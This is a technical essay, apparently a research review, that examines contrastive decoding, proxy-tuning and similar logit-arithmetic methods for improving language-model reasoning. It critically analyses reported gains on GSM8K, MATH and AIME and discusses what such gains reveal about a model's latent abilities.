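*Enhancing Learned Knowledge in LoRA Adapters Through Efficient Contrastive Decoding* has a result that runs against the preference for weak amateurs. LoRA is a cheap form of further training that adds a small set of new weights to a model and leaves the original ones alone. The small GSM8K gain already mentioned, from 27.06% to 28.43%, came from a Llama 2 7B expert with LoRA weights and a separate amateur, TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters. Contrast with the expert's own base model, Llama 2 7B without the added weights, raised the score to 33.06% instead. (The paper gives the second gain as 5.54 points, but its own scores differ by 6.00.)

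The base model scored 14.32% alone, so it was a competent amateur by the standards of these experiments. It differed from the expert only by the added training, so subtracting it should isolate what that training changed. TinyLlama differs from the expert in many other ways, and contrastive decoding amplifies those differences too.

Other results from the same study are much weaker. On CommonsenseQA, the added training had raised accuracy from 32.35% to 49.75%, a wider gap than on GSM8K, but contrast with the base model added only 0.12 points. With another model, Phi-2, GSM8K accuracy rose from 41.18% to 43.14%. These scores match 21 and 22 correct answers out of 51, and 41.18% is not a possible score on the full test of 1,319 problems, so the whole gain may come from one problem.

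Tao and colleagues compared amateurs from different stages of the same training. They trained four chat models for two passes over small Chinese datasets of legal questions, translated GSM8K problems and logic puzzles. For each, they kept the original model and the versions after one and two passes. They then made a fourth version by moving the two-pass model's weights further in the direction the second pass had moved them. This extrapolated model was the expert, and they tried each of the other three as the amateur.

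The two-pass model, which was the most similar to the extrapolated model, was the best amateur for every model and task. It raised the extrapolated model's accuracy by between 0.1 and 4.6 points, averaged over ten training runs. The one-pass model often added nothing. With the original model as the amateur, accuracy often dropped below that of the two-pass model decoded normally, especially in mathematics. Tao and colleagues conclude that similar errors matter more than a large gap in ability when both models come from the same training run.

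This seems to contradict the LoRA result, where the original model was the best amateur, but differences between the two studies might explain it. LoRA changes a model through a small set of weights, so the expert may keep more of the original model's errors. Tao and colleagues also started with models that already had general instruction training. They assume that these models were the weakest of the four versions, but a chat model can lose skill when it trains on a small set of short solutions. If the original models were better at arithmetic problems, that would be a much simpler explanation for why subtracting them did harm.

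Their error calculation treats only the two extremes of matching and independent errors, but extending it to the cases in between gives a rough idea of how close the errors have to be. If the amateur's errors are k times as large as the expert's, and r is the correlation between them, the variance after contrast, in units of the expert's own, is

(1 + beta)² + beta² × k² − 2 × beta × (1 + beta) × k × r.

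Contrast reduces the errors when this is less than 1. At a strength of 0.5, that requires

r > (5 + k²) / (6k).

If the amateur's errors are twice as large as the expert's, the correlation between the two models' errors must exceed 0.75. If the amateur's errors are 1.2 times as large, it must exceed 0.89. The required correlation is lowest, at about 0.745, when the amateur's errors are 2.24 times as large, and it reaches 1 when they are the same size as the expert's or five times as large. Outside that range, no correlation is high enough. On this account, the best amateur is clearly worse than the expert but makes similar errors.

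The calculation is consistent with the trigram model's failure and with a second copy of the expert being useless. But it concerns the size of errors in the logits, and contrast can enlarge those errors without changing which token ranks first. Nobody seems to have measured k or r for the LLaMA pairs, so the calculation can't yet explain why the finished 7B amateur failed.

### Contrast as a forecast of a larger model

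Chang and colleagues explain the preference for small amateurs differently. They assume that as models in a family grow, each token's logit rises or falls in a straight line with the logarithm of model size. Let N be the number of parameters. In a given context, a token then has

logit = a + b × log N,

where a and b are fixed numbers for that token. If the expert has N_e parameters and the amateur N_a, their logits differ by b × log (N_e / N_a). Contrast adds beta times this difference to the expert's logit, which gives

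a + b × [log N_e + beta × log (N_e / N_a)].

This is the logit of a model whose log size is the expression in square brackets. Contrast therefore reproduces a hypothetical larger model with

N_e × (N_e / N_a)^beta

parameters. For the 65-billion-parameter expert and its 1.5-billion-parameter amateur at a strength of 0.5, that is 65 billion times the square root of 43.3, or about 430 billion. (Chang and colleagues write the formula with a temperature, T, on the amateur. A T of 3 is the same as a beta of 0.5, apart from an overall scale that does not affect greedy decoding.)

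The theorem defines "well beyond the expert's ability" fairly exactly. In the earlier invented example, the expert's margin is −0.51 and the amateur's is −2.48. If these are the 65B and 1.5B models and the line is straight, the margin reaches zero at about 172 billion parameters. That is less than 430 billion, so contrast corrects the error. It can't correct an error that the family would still make at 430 billion parameters, or one that gets worse with size.

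We can roughly check the assumption of straight lines against the LLaMA family. The next table compares each expert's scores with contrastive decoding to the scores of the next larger real model without it. In every row, the real model is smaller than the hypothetical one.

| Expert | Size that contrast should reproduce | GSM8K and MATH with contrast | Next larger real model | Its GSM8K and MATH without contrast |
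|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 15B | 14.3 and 2.9 | 13B | 17.4 and 4.2 |
| 13B | 38B | 22.7 and 3.8 | 30B | 35.3 and 6.9 |
| 30B | 134B | 43.1 and 8.1 | 65B | 51.0 and 10.6 |

Contrast did worse than the real model every time. The comparison in the second row is slightly unfair to contrast, because the 30B model also trained on more text than the 13B model. Judging by where its GSM8K scores fall between those of the real models, contrast was equivalent to making the model 1.3 to 1.5 times larger, whereas the formula gives 2.2 to 4.5 times.

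No larger LLaMA model of that generation exists to compare with the 65B expert. A straight line through the scores of the 7B and 65B models, extended to 430 billion parameters, reaches about 85% on GSM8K and 17% on MATH. With contrastive decoding, the 65B expert scored 56.8% and 10.3%. The extrapolation is only an illustration, because the theorem is about logits rather than accuracy.

Contrast thus produced about a sixth of the 34 points the line adds on GSM8K. A sixth of the 6.4 points it adds on MATH would be 1.1 points, which is above the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the actual change, about +0.9. Much of the apparent failure on MATH may therefore be the same shortfall as on GSM8K, but on these rough figures that shortfall does not explain all of it.

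Two further results suggest that the straight lines do not continue indefinitely. Raising the contrast strength from 0.25 to 1 raises the hypothetical size from 167 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, but the expert's GSM8K accuracy fell by 13 points. With the fully trained 7B amateur, a strength of 0.5 should reproduce a model of about 198 billion parameters, which should beat the 65B expert, but this setting gave no gain.

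Chang and colleagues' own tests suggest that the assumption fits some model families better than others. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the right answers higher probability. On CommonsenseQA, contrast lowered perplexity from 8.38 to 6.18 for a Pythia model with an amateur about 100 times smaller, and from 9.12 to 7.23 for an OPT model with an amateur about 54 times smaller. Perplexity rose slightly, from 5.80 to 5.89, for a Qwen1.5 model whose amateur was only eight times smaller, and they suspect that this gap was too small.

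When the OPT models continued a passage, contrast improved factual accuracy much less than it did for Pythia. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that straight lines fit OPT less well. On four of their question sets, the 13-billion-parameter OPT model had worse perplexity than the 6.7-billion-parameter one. A larger model isn't always better, even within a family, so extrapolating along the line may make predictions worse.

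The theorem also requires the two models to have similar training data. If the amateur's data mentioned one politician far more often than the expert's did, subtraction would push the expert towards politicians the amateur's data mentioned less, whatever the question. The formula would treat this difference in data as an effect of model size.

### Overshooting on easy answers

Straight-line extrapolation of the logits explains the "obvious blindness" that makes contrast rank "invertebrates" above "bees". Suppose, with invented logits, that "bees" scores 5.0 in the amateur and 5.5 in the expert, while "invertebrates" scores 0 and 4.0. At a strength of 0.5, contrast gives "bees" 5.75 and "invertebrates" 6.0. The rarer word ranks higher because its logit rises by 4.0 between the two models, while the logit for "bees" rises by only 0.5. In a real model family, the steeper rise would probably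 level off before the rarer word overtook the obvious answer.

Another example from Chang and colleagues uses the text "President of the United States Joe Biden". The amateur can predict each word of this stock phrase from the words before it, so full-strength contrast gave all of the words probabilities near zero, although the expert had assigned them probabilities near one.

Their remedy, called asymptotic probability decoding, replaces the straight line with a curve that levels off. For each token they take the probabilities from several sizes of model and fit

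probability = limit + c × e^(−d × (log size − s)),

where c, d and s set the height, speed and starting point of the approach to the limit. (For a token whose probability rises with size, they first replace each probability by one minus itself.) The limit estimates what an infinitely large model would predict. Running every model at each step would be slow, so they train the small amateur until contrast with it gives probabilities close to these limits. This took a million lines of Wikipedia text, after which decoding costs no more than ordinary contrast.

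One of their tests kept the models fixed and varied the difficulty of questions from QASC, a set of science questions with supporting facts. Without the facts, ordinary contrast lowered the Pythia expert's perplexity from 8.13 to 7.74, and the new method did about equally well. Adding the facts to the prompt made the questions easier. Ordinary contrast then had almost no effect (5.70 to 5.69), while the new method lowered perplexity to 5.02. The amateur can presumably get the answer from the facts too, so ordinary contrast has little to amplify.

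Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern in their legal questions. They divided the test into thirds by the length of the two-pass model's answers, assuming that harder questions need longer reasoning. Contrasting the two-pass and one-pass models changed accuracy by −0.2 to +0.5 points on the shortest third, depending on the model, and raised it by 1.4 to 2.0 points on the longest third. Before contrast, the models scored only 59% to 62% on the longest third's true-or-false questions, where guessing would give about 50%.

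Both results fit poorly with a simple version of the conjecture in which contrast helps less as tasks get harder. In the second case, length might matter more than difficulty, because a longer answer gives contrast more chances to change something. Still, the results suggest that the gain is small when both models can do a task and grows as the task becomes too hard for the amateur. The conjecture then concerns tasks that are too hard for the expert as well, which neither test covers. Chang and colleagues even excluded every question whose right answer was not among the expert's 20 most probable tokens.

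### Skills that appear abruptly

Some skills seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Accuracy stays near zero, or at chance, across several sizes and then climbs quickly. If a skill appears only above 200 billion parameters, a 65-billion-parameter expert and its amateur both fail, and their accuracies show no trend to extrapolate. Contrastive decoding would then seem to have no difference to amplify.

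But the margin can improve while accuracy stays the same. In the invented case above, the margin rises steadily from −2.48 to −0.51 as the model grows from 1.5 billion to 65 billion parameters. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token at every size in that range, so accuracy stays at zero. At 172 billion parameters, accuracy would jump to 100%. Contrasting the 1.5-billion and 65-billion models gives the right token, even though each picks the wrong one alone.

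Scoring whole answers has the same effect, because small improvements compound over tokens as they do over the steps of a solution. If an answer needs ten correct tokens, raising the probability of getting each one right from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9 raises accuracy from 0.1% to 2.8% and then to 35%. A graph of accuracy would stay nearly flat for a long stretch and then climb steeply.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many sudden jumps have this cause. When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many tokens needed changing, instead of by whether the whole answer was right, improvement with size looked gradual. If that is generally true, contrast could sometimes bring out a skill before either model shows it, which would contradict the strong form of the conjecture.

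Later work makes this less certain. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues found that on multiple-choice tests, the probability of the right answer is easier to predict from model size than accuracy is, because accuracy also depends on the probabilities of particular wrong answers, which change less regularly. The margin is hard to predict for the same reason. If a plausible wrong token gains probability as fast as the right one, the margin doesn't change, and if it gains faster, contrastive decoding makes the error worse.

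Some jumps in performance may be real. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that performance on some tests stays at the level of guessing until a model's general error in predicting text falls below a threshold. They found this even with measures that give credit for small increases in the right answer's probability. If both models' error were above such a threshold, contrastive decoding would have no useful difference to amplify.

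Even a real trend may be hard to estimate from two models. Chang and colleagues tried fitting their curves separately for each token during decoding, without training the amateur. With Pythia, this did little better than the expert alone on most of their question sets and slightly worse on some. They attribute this to noise in how individual token probabilities change with model size. A trend that is smooth when averaged over thousands of tokens may be too irregular to extrapolate at the single token that decides an answer.

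Abrupt emergence probably doesn't explain the MATH result as a whole, because accuracy was already rising steadily with size across the four LLaMA models that O'Brien and Lewis tested. Single techniques could still appear abruptly. For example, all four models might lack a method for complex square roots even as their scores rise on easier problems. Contrastive decoding would then have something to amplify on the easier problems but not on those that require the missing method.

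## Do later gains on competition mathematics refute the claim?

Since 2025, several groups have reported that adjusting a model's scores during decoding helps it solve competition problems harder than most of those in MATH. A common test is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students with 30 problems a year. None of these gains clearly refutes the claim that contrast cannot help on tasks well beyond the expert's ability. Some methods contrast a model with a weakened version of itself, but most of the models in those experiments could already solve a large share of the problems. Other methods add the difference between two small models to a large one, which the claim does not cover.

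### Contrast only where the model is unsure

Tang and colleagues' method, Confidence-Driven Contrastive Decoding, uses one model as both expert and amateur. For each token of a solution it goes through four steps:

1. The model scores the possible next tokens as usual. The method measures its confidence by averaging −log(probability) over the k most probable tokens. The average is high when one token dominates, because the others then have very small probabilities. With k at 2, an even split gives 0.69, and a split of 99% to 1% gives 2.31.
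2. The method compares this value with the values for recent tokens.
3. If the value is unusually low, the model also scores the next token from a second copy of the text, in which placeholders hide some of the earlier words. The method then applies the usual formula, with the second copy's logits in the amateur's place. Otherwise it leaves the scores alone.
4. The chosen token joins the solution. If the model was unusually confident, the second copy gets a meaningless placeholder instead of that token.

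Tang and colleagues argue that the words the model predicts confidently do the most to constrain what follows. Hiding them leaves the model less certain, so subtracting the resulting predictions should favour tokens that fit the full working. They tested three Qwen3 models on two years of the AIME and on two university-run contests for school students, BRUMO and HMMT. Each cell shows the percentage of correct solutions, first without contrast and then with it.

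| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BRUMO 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 73.3 → 77.1 | 63.8 → 67.9 | 61.7 → 65.0 | 42.9 → 46.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8 → 78.8 | 67.9 → 71.7 | 69.6 → 72.5 | 44.6 → 47.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.6 → 81.7 | 68.8 → 73.8 | 72.8 → 75.0 | 49.2 → 50.8 |

All twelve scores rose, by 3.4 points on average. But each score rests on eight sampled solutions to each problem, or 240 solutions for a set of 30. The smallest model's gain of 3.75 points on AIME 2024 is therefore nine more correct solutions out of 240. Sampling luck alone gives that difference a standard error of up to 3.9 points. (The error is smaller if the model nearly always solves some problems and nearly always fails others.)

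The AIME 2025 results also overstate the method's gains, because Tang and colleagues tried four pairs of confidence thresholds on that test and the table shows the best of the four for each model. With the worst of the four, the gains would have been 0.3, 0.0 and 2.5 points instead of 4.2, 3.8 and 5.0. The other three tests are a fairer check, because they were run with settings chosen on AIME 2025. The average gain on those tests was 3.1 points. If BRUMO and HMMT also have 30 problems each, the standard error of that average is at most 1.4 points, so the method probably did help on these problems, though not by much.

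It's less clear that the gain came from contrast in the intended sense. Subtracting an amateur whose distribution is nearly flat has much the same effect as lowering the temperature, and Tang and colleagues deliberately make the second copy's distribution flatter. They compare the result with sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Lowering the temperature at the uncertain tokens might work just as well, but they don't report testing that.

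Contrast also made the 8B model's AIME solutions much shorter, with fewer words such as "wait". This change can't fully explain the higher scores, because the model's BRUMO and HMMT solutions stayed about the same length and its scores there still rose by around three points.

### Two words that make an amateur

*Less is More* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Minimal Test-Time Intervention, which uses a similar idea. The method acts only where the entropy of the next-token distribution exceeds a threshold, meaning that the model's prediction is uncertain. At those tokens it appends the words "OUTPUT ERROR" to the text, scores the vocabulary again with the same model, and subtracts the new scores from the original ones. Its weight is equivalent to a contrast strength of 0.5.

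The AIME 2024 results below are again averages over eight runs. Yang and colleagues tried five thresholds from 0.1 to 2.0.

| Model | No contrast | Contrast at every token | Threshold of 0.5 | Best of five thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 54.2 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 62.9 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 68.3 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8 | 73.3 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.3 | 75.4 | 80.8 | 81.7 |
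| Qwen3-32B | 79.6 | 72.9 | 84.6 | 84.6 |

The 11.25-point gain for Ling-mini-2.0 in the paper's abstract is the largest of the five for that model. With the threshold set to 0.5 for every model, the changes range from −2.5 to +8.3 points and average 3.3.

Another Ling-mini-2.0 result shows how noisy these scores are. At the highest threshold, the method acted on 0.01% of tokens, which is at most about three per solution because solutions were capped at 32,768 tokens. The score still rose from 60.0% to 65.0%, or twelve more correct solutions. Acting on so few tokens could in principle produce that gain, but the standard error is about 4.4 points, so chance is the simpler explanation.

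When Tang and colleagues ran the same method, it lowered the Qwen3-4B score from 73.3% to 72.4% on AIME 2024 and from 42.9% to 40.0% on HMMT. But it raised the Qwen3-8B score on HMMT from 44.6% to 53.3%, far more than their own method did. (Half of the scores they give for it, including the 72.4%, are not possible averages over 240 solutions, so they may contain misprints.)

On three other tests, DeepSeek-R1-7B also improved when the appended text was "apple" or "OUTPUT CORRECT", though less than with "OUTPUT ERROR". Some of the gain therefore doesn't depend on an amateur that predicts mistakes. Yang and colleagues say they can't explain this.

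On MATH itself, their intervention raised DeepSeek-R1-7B's score with greedy decoding from 84.6% to 93.6% on the 500-problem sample, about 45 more problems. Applying contrast at every token gave 92.4%. But greedy decoding suits this model badly. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it produced highly repetitive text and scored only 29.3%, against 51.5% with the intervention. The MATH gain may therefore come largely from reducing repetition, which is what Li and colleagues designed contrastive decoding to do.

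An appendix to the same paper tests a method closer to the 2023 one. Yang and colleagues subtracted the token scores of a weaker model (the amateur), which they do not name, from those of Ling-mini-2.0. Subtracting half of the amateur's log probability at every token raised the AIME 2024 score from 60.0% to 65.0%, and doing so only at uncertain tokens raised it to as much as 70.0%. Subtracting one and a half times the log probability at every token cut the score to 3.3%.

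The collapse occurs because the amateur gets more weight than the expert. If the two models agree exactly, the score is log(p) − 1.5 × log(p) = −0.5 × log(p), which is highest for the least probable token. O'Brien and Lewis's formula avoids this at any strength because it always gives the expert more weight. The milder setting ranks tokens as that formula does at a contrast strength of 1. Its 5-point gain again amounts to twelve solutions.

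### Hard for people, but not for the expert

Neither paper tests the claim about tasks well beyond the expert's ability. The AIME is much harder for people than most of MATH, but Qwen3-4B solved 73% of the 2024 problems without contrast, whereas LLaMA-65B solved 10.6% of MATH. Every model in the two tables above scores at least 42.9% without contrast. A defender of the conjecture would expect contrast to help at that level, provided the weakened copy is worse at the uncertain tokens. Tang and colleagues also report a gain on AIME 2025 for a weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, but that model scored 18.8% on the same test in one of the experiments described below.

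The informative cases would be the problems that these models almost never solve. The 4B model failed about 57% of its attempts at HMMT problems, and some of those problems may well be far beyond it. But both papers report only averages, so the extra correct solutions could all come from problems that the model already solved in some of its eight attempts.

The results bear on one rival explanation for the 2023 failure on MATH, that contrast spoils long calculations by disturbing easy tokens. In Yang and colleagues' table, contrast at every token lowered four of the five scores, while contrast only at uncertain tokens mostly raised them. When they applied contrast only to tokens with an entropy of 1.5 or less, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 71.7%, whereas contrast on the remaining tokens raised it to 78.3%. The drop is only five solutions, and their formula lacks the plausibility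 mask that the 2023 method used to protect the easiest tokens. Still, the pattern suggests that a two-model contrast on MATH might have done better if it had been applied only to uncertain tokens.

### Taking the difference from other models

A separate line of work began with an attempt to reduce toxic language. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) trained one copy of a small GPT-2 model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. They added the difference between the two copies' logits to those of a larger GPT-2 model. This cut the share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 52.0% to 11.8%.

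They also tried replacing the harmless copy with the large model itself. The formula then becomes (1 + strength) × large model's logit − strength × toxic model's logit, the same formula O'Brien and Lewis used two years later. This version left the toxic share at 19.1% and produced less fluent text.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, turned the idea towards useful skills. Their method, proxy-tuning, needs a small model that has had extra training, called the guider here, and the same small model before that training. Each token's score is

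large model's logit + strength × (guider's logit − untrained small model's logit).

Proxy-tuning fixes the strength at 1. It is meant to give the large model the benefit of the training without having to train it.

In terms of margins between a right token and a wrong one, with m_L for the large model, m_G for the guider and m_U for its untrained version, this gives

new margin = m_L + strength × (m_G − m_U).

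In contrastive decoding, the correction is beta × (m_e − m_a), so it depends on the expert's own advantage over the amateur. Here the correction depends on how much training improved the small model's margin, and the large model's margin does not appear in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the large model's margin is −2.0, the untrained small model's is −3.0, and the trained small model's is −0.5. All three models prefer the wrong token. At a strength of 1, the new margin is −2.0 + 2.5, or +0.5, so the right token scores higher. Contrasting the large model with the untrained small one at the default strength of 0.5 gives −1.5, and only a strength above 2 would correct the choice.

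When the strength is 1, the terms can be reordered as guider's logit + (large model's logit − untrained small model's logit). Liu and colleagues point out that this looks like contrastive decoding between two untrained models, with the result added to the guider. The sum can therefore be read as adding the effect of the guider's training to the large model or the effect of the large model's size to the guider, so we can't tell from the formula which model supplies the skill.

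### Results with a small guider

Proxy-tuning with a 7-billion-parameter chat model as the guider raised Llama 2 70B's GSM8K score from 9.6% to 32.0%. The guider scored 23.0% alone. A guider trained on GSM8K's training problems scored 40.6% alone and raised the large model's score to 53.9%. Training the large model directly on those problems gave 67.9%.

In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to harder problems and called the method ThinkLogit. Their large model was Qwen2.5-32B, which writes fairly short solutions and seldom checks them. The guider had only 1.5 billion parameters, but it had been trained on 800,000 long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that backtracks and verifies its steps. The last column of the table shows a 32-billion-parameter model that had the same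 kind of training. All scores are averages over eight samples per problem.

| Test | Large model alone | Guider alone | Combined | Fully trained 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 (an easier contest) | 57.2 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 76.9 |
| MATH, level 5 | 44.7 | 47.5 | 55.3 | 72.7 |
| GPQA | 36.9 | 28.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 |
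| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 48.3 | 36.2 | 54.1 | 75.4 |

The AIME 2025 row most resembles the 2023 experiment. The large model started at 8.3%, a little below LLaMA-65B's score on MATH, and a change in decoding more than doubled its accuracy. The gain was 26 correct solutions out of 240, or about 3.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. But the combination got only one more solution right than the guider alone. On AIME 2024, it got 15 more than the guider, or 1.7 standard errors.

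The strength of the guidance matters a great deal. In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues report that halving it gave 5.8% on AIME 2025 and 36.6% on AMC 2023, both below the large model's scores without guidance. At half strength, the AIME solutions were still almost four times as long as unguided ones. Perhaps the weaker guidance was enough to make the large model's solutions long like the guider's, but not enough for the large model to benefit from the extra length.

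At about the same time, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method in *RAST*. They used guiders trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training reinforces the solutions that reach the right answer. A 14-billion-parameter guider raised Qwen2.5-32B from 68.6% to 80.7% on the MATH sample and from 3.3% to 18.3% on AIME 2024. The guider alone scored 78.2% and 14.4%. Reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B itself gave 81.3% and 27.6%.

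The starting score of 3.3% on the AIME is misleadingly low. It represents one problem solved out of 30 in a single greedy run, while the other scores are averages over 32 sampled runs. Zhang and colleagues measured 14.6% for the same model on the same problems with sampling. Against that baseline, the gain would be under 4 points instead of 15, although the two groups' prompts and settings also differ.

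### Does the guider bring in a skill or release one?

The guider may contribute ability that the large model lacks, or it may only change the large model's style of working in a way that reveals ability the model already has. The evidence supports the first explanation on some tasks and the second on others.

Guidance can give a large model information that was not in its training data. Liu and colleagues' GSM8K guider had learned from its training solutions to put four hash marks before each final answer. The combined models did the same in over 99.7% of their answers, although the large models had never trained on those solutions. In another test, a small model trained on recent news articles guided GPT-3.5, whose training data reportedly ended in September 2021. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about later events rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though the guider alone scored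 37.2%.

Sometimes the guider seems to account for nearly all of the combined model's performance. When Liu and colleagues guided Llama 2 models with a 7-billion-parameter programming model, the combination scored below the guider in three of four tests. On AIME 2025, the large model likewise added almost nothing to the guider's own score. Replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter guider with a 7-billion-parameter one raised the combined AIME 2024 score from 22.5% to 35.8%. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the method transfers the guider's particular abilities, but they don't report the larger guider's own score. Yang and colleagues measured 54.2% on the same problems for what appears to be the same model, with a length limit four times as high, so the large model may have lowered the guider's score.

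Other results are hard to explain unless the large model already had much of the ability. On GPQA and LiveCodeBench, the guider scored 8 and 12 points below the large model, yet adding its difference raised the large model's scores by 5 and 6 points. The guider could have supplied a way of working through problems, but it can hardly have supplied better scientific knowledge than the large model had. Words that signal backtracking or checking were almost absent from the large model's own solutions and common in the combined ones.

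The clearest evidence for release comes from one of Zhang and colleagues' guiders, which was trained by reinforcement learning on only one or two problems (the two versions of the paper differ on the number). On 262 problems from levels 4 and 5 of MATH, it raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 50.8% to 61.1%, while the guider trained on 800,000 solutions raised it to 60.7%. One or two problems can't teach much mathematics, so the large model presumably already knew enough to solve the extra problems.

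On the AIME, the guider with little training raised the 2024 and 2025 scores only to 17.5% and 11.2%, compared with 22.5% and 19.2% for the other guider. It may be that a change of style is enough on problems within the large model's ability, while harder ones also require something the guider has learned. The numbers are too small to be sure, since a gain of 2.9 points on an AIME set is only seven more correct solutions.

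But even on the AIME, the large model was probably capable of more than its unguided score suggested. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B reached 32.9% on the 2024 problems and 25.4% on the 2025 ones after training on only 1,000 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Both scores are higher than the 1.5-billion-parameter guider achieved alone or in combination. The instruction tuning may account for part of the difference, but a thousand examples seem more likely to have changed how the model uses its knowledge than to have added much to it.

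Making the model write more is not enough to raise its accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues forced it to continue by inserting "Wait" whenever it tried to stop, its solutions on AIME 2025 grew from about 1,100 to 8,000 tokens, but its accuracy fell from 8.3% to 7.1%. Training it on 10,000 of the small guider's correct solutions left its accuracy on that test unchanged at 8.3%.

The GSM8K gains in proxy-tuning also look like release. Llama 2 70B scored 9.6% because Liu and colleagues gave it bare questions with no worked examples. The older LLaMA-65B scored 51.0% in O'Brien and Lewis's experiments, where the prompt showed it how to reason. In one published case, the smaller 13B model answered a multi-step problem with only "$16", while the guided version worked through the steps and reached the right answer, $18. Guidance affected the set-up of a calculation more than its result. It raised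 the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 to the left of an equals sign and 0.056 to the right, where only one answer is correct.

Ouyang and colleagues offer a more direct argument for release. They took 50 solutions to MATH problems written by the 32B model after reinforcement learning and fed them, token by token, to the same model from before that training. The original model's top-ranked token matched the one in the solution at 95.2% of positions. They infer that reinforcement learning changes only a few tokens, which mark steps such as checking a result or trying another approach.

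This evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests. The trained model's solutions to such problems average about 660 tokens, so a disagreement rate of 4.8% means the original model would have chosen differently at roughly 30 tokens per solution, and a few of those could decide the answer. The test also gives the original model all the earlier tokens, including the ones it wouldn't have chosen, so it only has to follow the argument, which is easier than finding it.

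Some of ThinkLogit's failures suggest that this kind of guidance can make a model reconsider its work without giving it the idea a problem requires. One AIME problem concerns all the segments of length 1 that run from the horizontal axis to the vertical axis. The task is to find the one point on a particular segment that no other segment in the family passes through. The quick solution depends on noticing that the segments are all tangent to one curve, and that the point is where the given segment touches it. The guided model set up the equations correctly but did not notice this. It rederived the same conditions in different notation for more than 1,000 tokens, then guessed.

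### What the limit covers

The claimed limit concerns what the expert has learned better than the amateur, so it need not apply when a third model supplies the difference. If a large model and its amateur are equally poor at predicting a decisive token, contrasting them can help only by luck, but a guider that has learned to predict it can still change the choice. ThinkLogit's gains therefore don't refute the claim, whether the guider adds a skill, in which case the difference doesn't come from the large model, or draws out a skill the large model already has, in which case the problem was within its ability. *LightReasoner* isn't a counterexample either, since it trains the expert on the contrast and draws its training problems from GSM8K.

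These results do rule out the broader claim that no adjustment to the scores at decoding time can help a model on problems it almost always fails. Qwen2.5-32B failed 92% of the time on AIME 2025, and adjusting its scores more than doubled its success rate. Unlike ordinary contrastive decoding, though, this method requires first training the guider on long solutions from a much stronger model.

Guided decoding has a similar limit, because training must have improved the guider's margin at the decisive token by enough to overcome the large model's preference for the wrong one. Ouyang and colleagues found relatively modest gains on the AIME, and suggest that small guiders may not capture the reasoning such problems need. With Llama 3.1 70B and an 8-billion-parameter guider, the score rose from 56.1% to 82.2% on GSM8K, from 26.2% to 33.1% on MATH, and from 0.0% to 2.8% on AIME 2024. The guider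 had trained on problems from GSM8K and MATH, which may partly explain the larger gains on those benchmarks.

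## What do success and failure with a decoding method say about a model's abilities?

An evaluator can learn more from a decoding method that works than from one that fails. If a method uses only a model's own probabilities and raises its score by more than luck or guessing could explain, the model must already have had the ability in some form, because its parameters haven't changed. If the score doesn't rise, the model may lack the ability, or the method may be a poor way to bring it out. On MATH, for example, contrastive decoding left LLaMA-65B's accuracy at about 10%, but a vote over 256 of the model's own solutions doubled it.

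The words "in some form" include weak kinds of ability. The model might solve a problem only when it happens to start its answer well, or it might remember the answer, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B seems to do for part of MATH500. A higher score can also have little to do with the task. On yes-or-no questions about pictures, contrastive decoding sometimes raised accuracy just by making "Yes" answers more common. An evaluator should therefore check whether simply making one answer more common raises the score as much.

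### When another model supplies the difference

Contrastive decoding uses a second model, the amateur, so the gain could in principle come from the amateur. This is unlikely when the amateur is a smaller model trained on the same data, because it probably knows nothing about the task that the expert doesn't. It is much more likely if someone has trained the amateur on the task.

Suppose the expert knows nothing about a question with four options and gives each a probability of 0.25. The amateur, which has been trained to give wrong answers, gives the right option 0.01 and each of the others 0.33. At a contrast strength of 0.5, the right option scores 0.25 × 25^0.5, or 1.25, and each wrong one scores about 0.22. Contrastive decoding selects the right answer, but all the knowledge came from whoever labelled the amateur's training data. Choosing the option that the amateur rates lowest would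 work just as well, and testing this would show that the expert contributed nothing.

When a method adds a guider model, the matching check is to run the guider alone. On AIME 2025, ThinkLogit scored only 0.4 points higher than its guider did alone. The next table compares contrastive decoding with other ways of drawing out an ability.

| Method | What it uses besides the model's own probabilities | What a gain suggests about the original model |
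|---|---|---|
| Favouring solutions that the model finds likely | Nothing | It had the ability |
| Voting over many samples | Nothing | It had the ability |
| Contrast with a weaker model | The weaker model's probabilities | It probably had the ability, unless the weaker model trained on the task |
| Checking many samples against an answer key | The answer key | It can produce the answer but may not recognise it |
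| Adding a trained guider | Whatever the guider learned | It had the ability, or the guider supplied it |
| Further training | Solutions or checked answers | It had the ability, or it learned it |

### Counting successes over many attempts

The most direct way to look for a hidden ability is to let the model try many times. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

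pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

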